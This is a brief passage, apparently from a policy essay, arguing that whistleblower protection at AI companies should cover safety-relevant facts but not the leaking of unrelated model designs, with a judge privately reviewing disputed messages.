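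The protection should cover facts relevant to safety but let a company discipline someone who hands over unrelated model designs. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, a judge could then read the messages in private and decide whether they contained safety information or unrelated designs.
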